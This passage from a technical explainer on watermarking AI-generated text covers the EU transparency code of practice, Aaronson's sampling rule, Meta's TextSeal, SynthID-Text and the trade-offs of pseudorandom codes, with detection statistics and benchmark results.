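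The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains what this means. The code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the law. Marks should survive ordinary changes such as word substitution, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also consider deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. They show robustness by measuring error rates, and the code doesn't require a theorem or a cryptographic assumption.

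As written, some of these demands exceed what any pseudorandom code can do. No theorem about random or limited edits covers a full paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result suggests that no watermark can survive every rewrite that preserves quality. The qualification about feasibility is therefore important. The code of practice acknowledges that marks in plain text may be less reliable. It requires marks in text longer than 200 tokens, but lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. A log of responses may supplement the watermark but can't replace it.

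The code also requires an "imperceptible" watermark, which is weaker than an undetectable one. To make different companies' detectors work together by February 2027, a provider may add a publicly readable signpost indicating which detector to use, so anyone could recognise marked text without a key. This is one of several permitted options, but it shows that regulators want to help people identify AI-generated text and value secrecy only as protection against tampering.

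### Aaronson's rule and Meta's TextSeal

SynthID-Text belongs to a family of watermarks that began with a proposal by Scott Aaronson in 2022. His rule, often called Gumbel-max sampling, has no tournament. A PRF takes the key, the recent tokens and a candidate token v, and returns a number R_v between 0 and 1. The sampler outputs the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the model's probability for v. If "soup", "bread" and "rice" have the numbers 0.40, 0.72 and 0.55, the rule compares 0.40² = 0.16, 0.72^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.33 and 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, and "bread" wins.

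The exponent 1/p_v ensures that each token v is chosen with probability p_v. For a uniform R_v, −ln(R_v)/p_v behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_v. The token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) has the shortest waiting time. Since the rates add up to 1, token v has the shortest waiting time with probability p_v.

The detector sums −ln(1 − R) over the tokens in the text. Unmarked tokens average 1. A marked token that the model gave probability 1/n averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for one of two equally likely tokens and about 2.9 for a token with probability 1/10. The total for unmarked text has an exactly known distribution, so a provider can compute the threshold for any false-alarm rate it chooses.

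Aaronson's rule always gives the same answer to the same prompt under the same key. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, May 2026) reduces this repetition by keeping two keys and picking one at random for each token. By default, it uses the second key 10% of the time, so two answers to the "apple" or "orange" question agree 91% of the time, down from 100%. Using each key half the time lowers this to 75%, but detection then needs twice as much text as with one key. Repeated queries can still reveal the mark at either setting, so the separation doesn't apply to TextSeal.

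A result on code shows how a fixed key can matter even when the sampler is distortion-free. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen 3.5-27B's score fell with the watermark from 97.0% to 93.3% at one temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at another. Every answer that failed only with the watermark omitted a line importing a name the program uses. Possibly these answers reach the same window just before that line would appear, and the key then makes the same omission more likely each time. The drop may also be chance, since Sander and colleagues found that changing the key or the random seed changed scores by similar amounts. If the watermark were undetectable, chance would be the only explanation.

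Watermarking barely changed average scores over 12 benchmarks. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties. On the same kind of questions, with answers averaging about 150 tokens, the detector found 63% of watermarked responses at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. It can also search a document for watermarked passages, and it found a 400-token watermarked block in a 12,000-token text with high confidence when a test of the whole document failed.

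Sander and colleagues report stronger detection for TextSeal than for SynthID-Text at the same variety between answers, but the comparison isn't quite even. They tested TextSeal with a detector that uses a small language model to give more weight to unpredictable tokens, but tested SynthID-Text with a standard statistical test instead of the trained detector that Dathathri and colleagues prefer. That choice was reasonable because the trained detector has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, which matters when a result could support an accusation.

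TextSeal's PRF is a fast hash that uses multiplications by large primes and a bit shift. The key is only added to a weighted sum of the tokens, so two inputs with equal sums get the same value under every key. A truly random function has no such pattern. This matters little for detecting a watermarked paragraph, but a proof that assumes a secure PRF doesn't automatically apply to this hash. A standard cryptographic function would fix this but would be somewhat slower.

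### What a pseudorandom code would add

A PRC would stop outsiders from learning the watermark by collecting responses. Dathathri and colleagues list stealing and spoofing among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. An attacker who works out which words the key makes more likely after common phrases can avoid those words, or use them to make human writing look watermarked. A PRC would also keep repeated answers as varied as the unmarked model's, or close enough that no efficient test could detect a difference.

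The change to the sampler would be small. Both one layer of a SynthID-Text tournament and Mazor and colleagues' sampler draw two tokens and prefer one of them. The tournament layer prefers the token that scores 1, while their sampler prefers the token whose hash matches a codeword bit. SynthID-Text gets its variation from the changing context, and their scheme gets it from a fresh codeword. But because of the separation, no black-box method can use the existing keyed hash to make codewords that tolerate constant noise.

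The main drawback is the amount of text needed for detection. Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, with a new pair each time. With Aaronson's rule, marked text scores ten standard deviations above the average for unmarked text after 400 tokens. With Christ and Gunn's code and Mazor's hashed tokens, a sampler that reads the probabilities can match 75% of the codeword bits. If the encoder also adds 10% noise, parity checks on three positions need about 25,000 tokens to reach the same ten standard deviations, and they are far too easy to attack. Checks on ten positions need about nine billion tokens.

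Published tests on text are consistent with this. In Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek experiments, Christ and Gunn's watermark was detectable only at temperatures too high to produce readable text. Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, on passages as short as a few hundred tokens. A provider that has to mark everything over 200 tokens can't use a code that needs tens of thousands of tokens.

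With an undetectable mark, a provider would also lose a way to detect that another model was trained on its output. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 marked solutions from a larger one, and the small model learned the key's biases well enough for the key's holder to detect them. SynthID-Text and Aaronson's rule left similar traces. A model can learn these biases because they recur in the same contexts. If the mark were undetectable, no efficient training method could produce a model that predicts new marked text better than unmarked text, because that model could be used to tell the two apart.
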